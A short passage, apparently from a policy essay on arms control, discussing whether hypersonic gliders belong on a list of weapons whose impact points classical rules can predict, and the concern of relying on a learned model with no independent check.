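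The list also offers little help where no good classical path exists. Written rules can predict where a coasting missile will land, but a glider can turn towards another city after the prediction. Including gliders in the list might require a state to promise something its engineers cannot deliver, while leaving them out could make a learned component the only source of a prediction about one of the newest weapons, with no second path to check it against.
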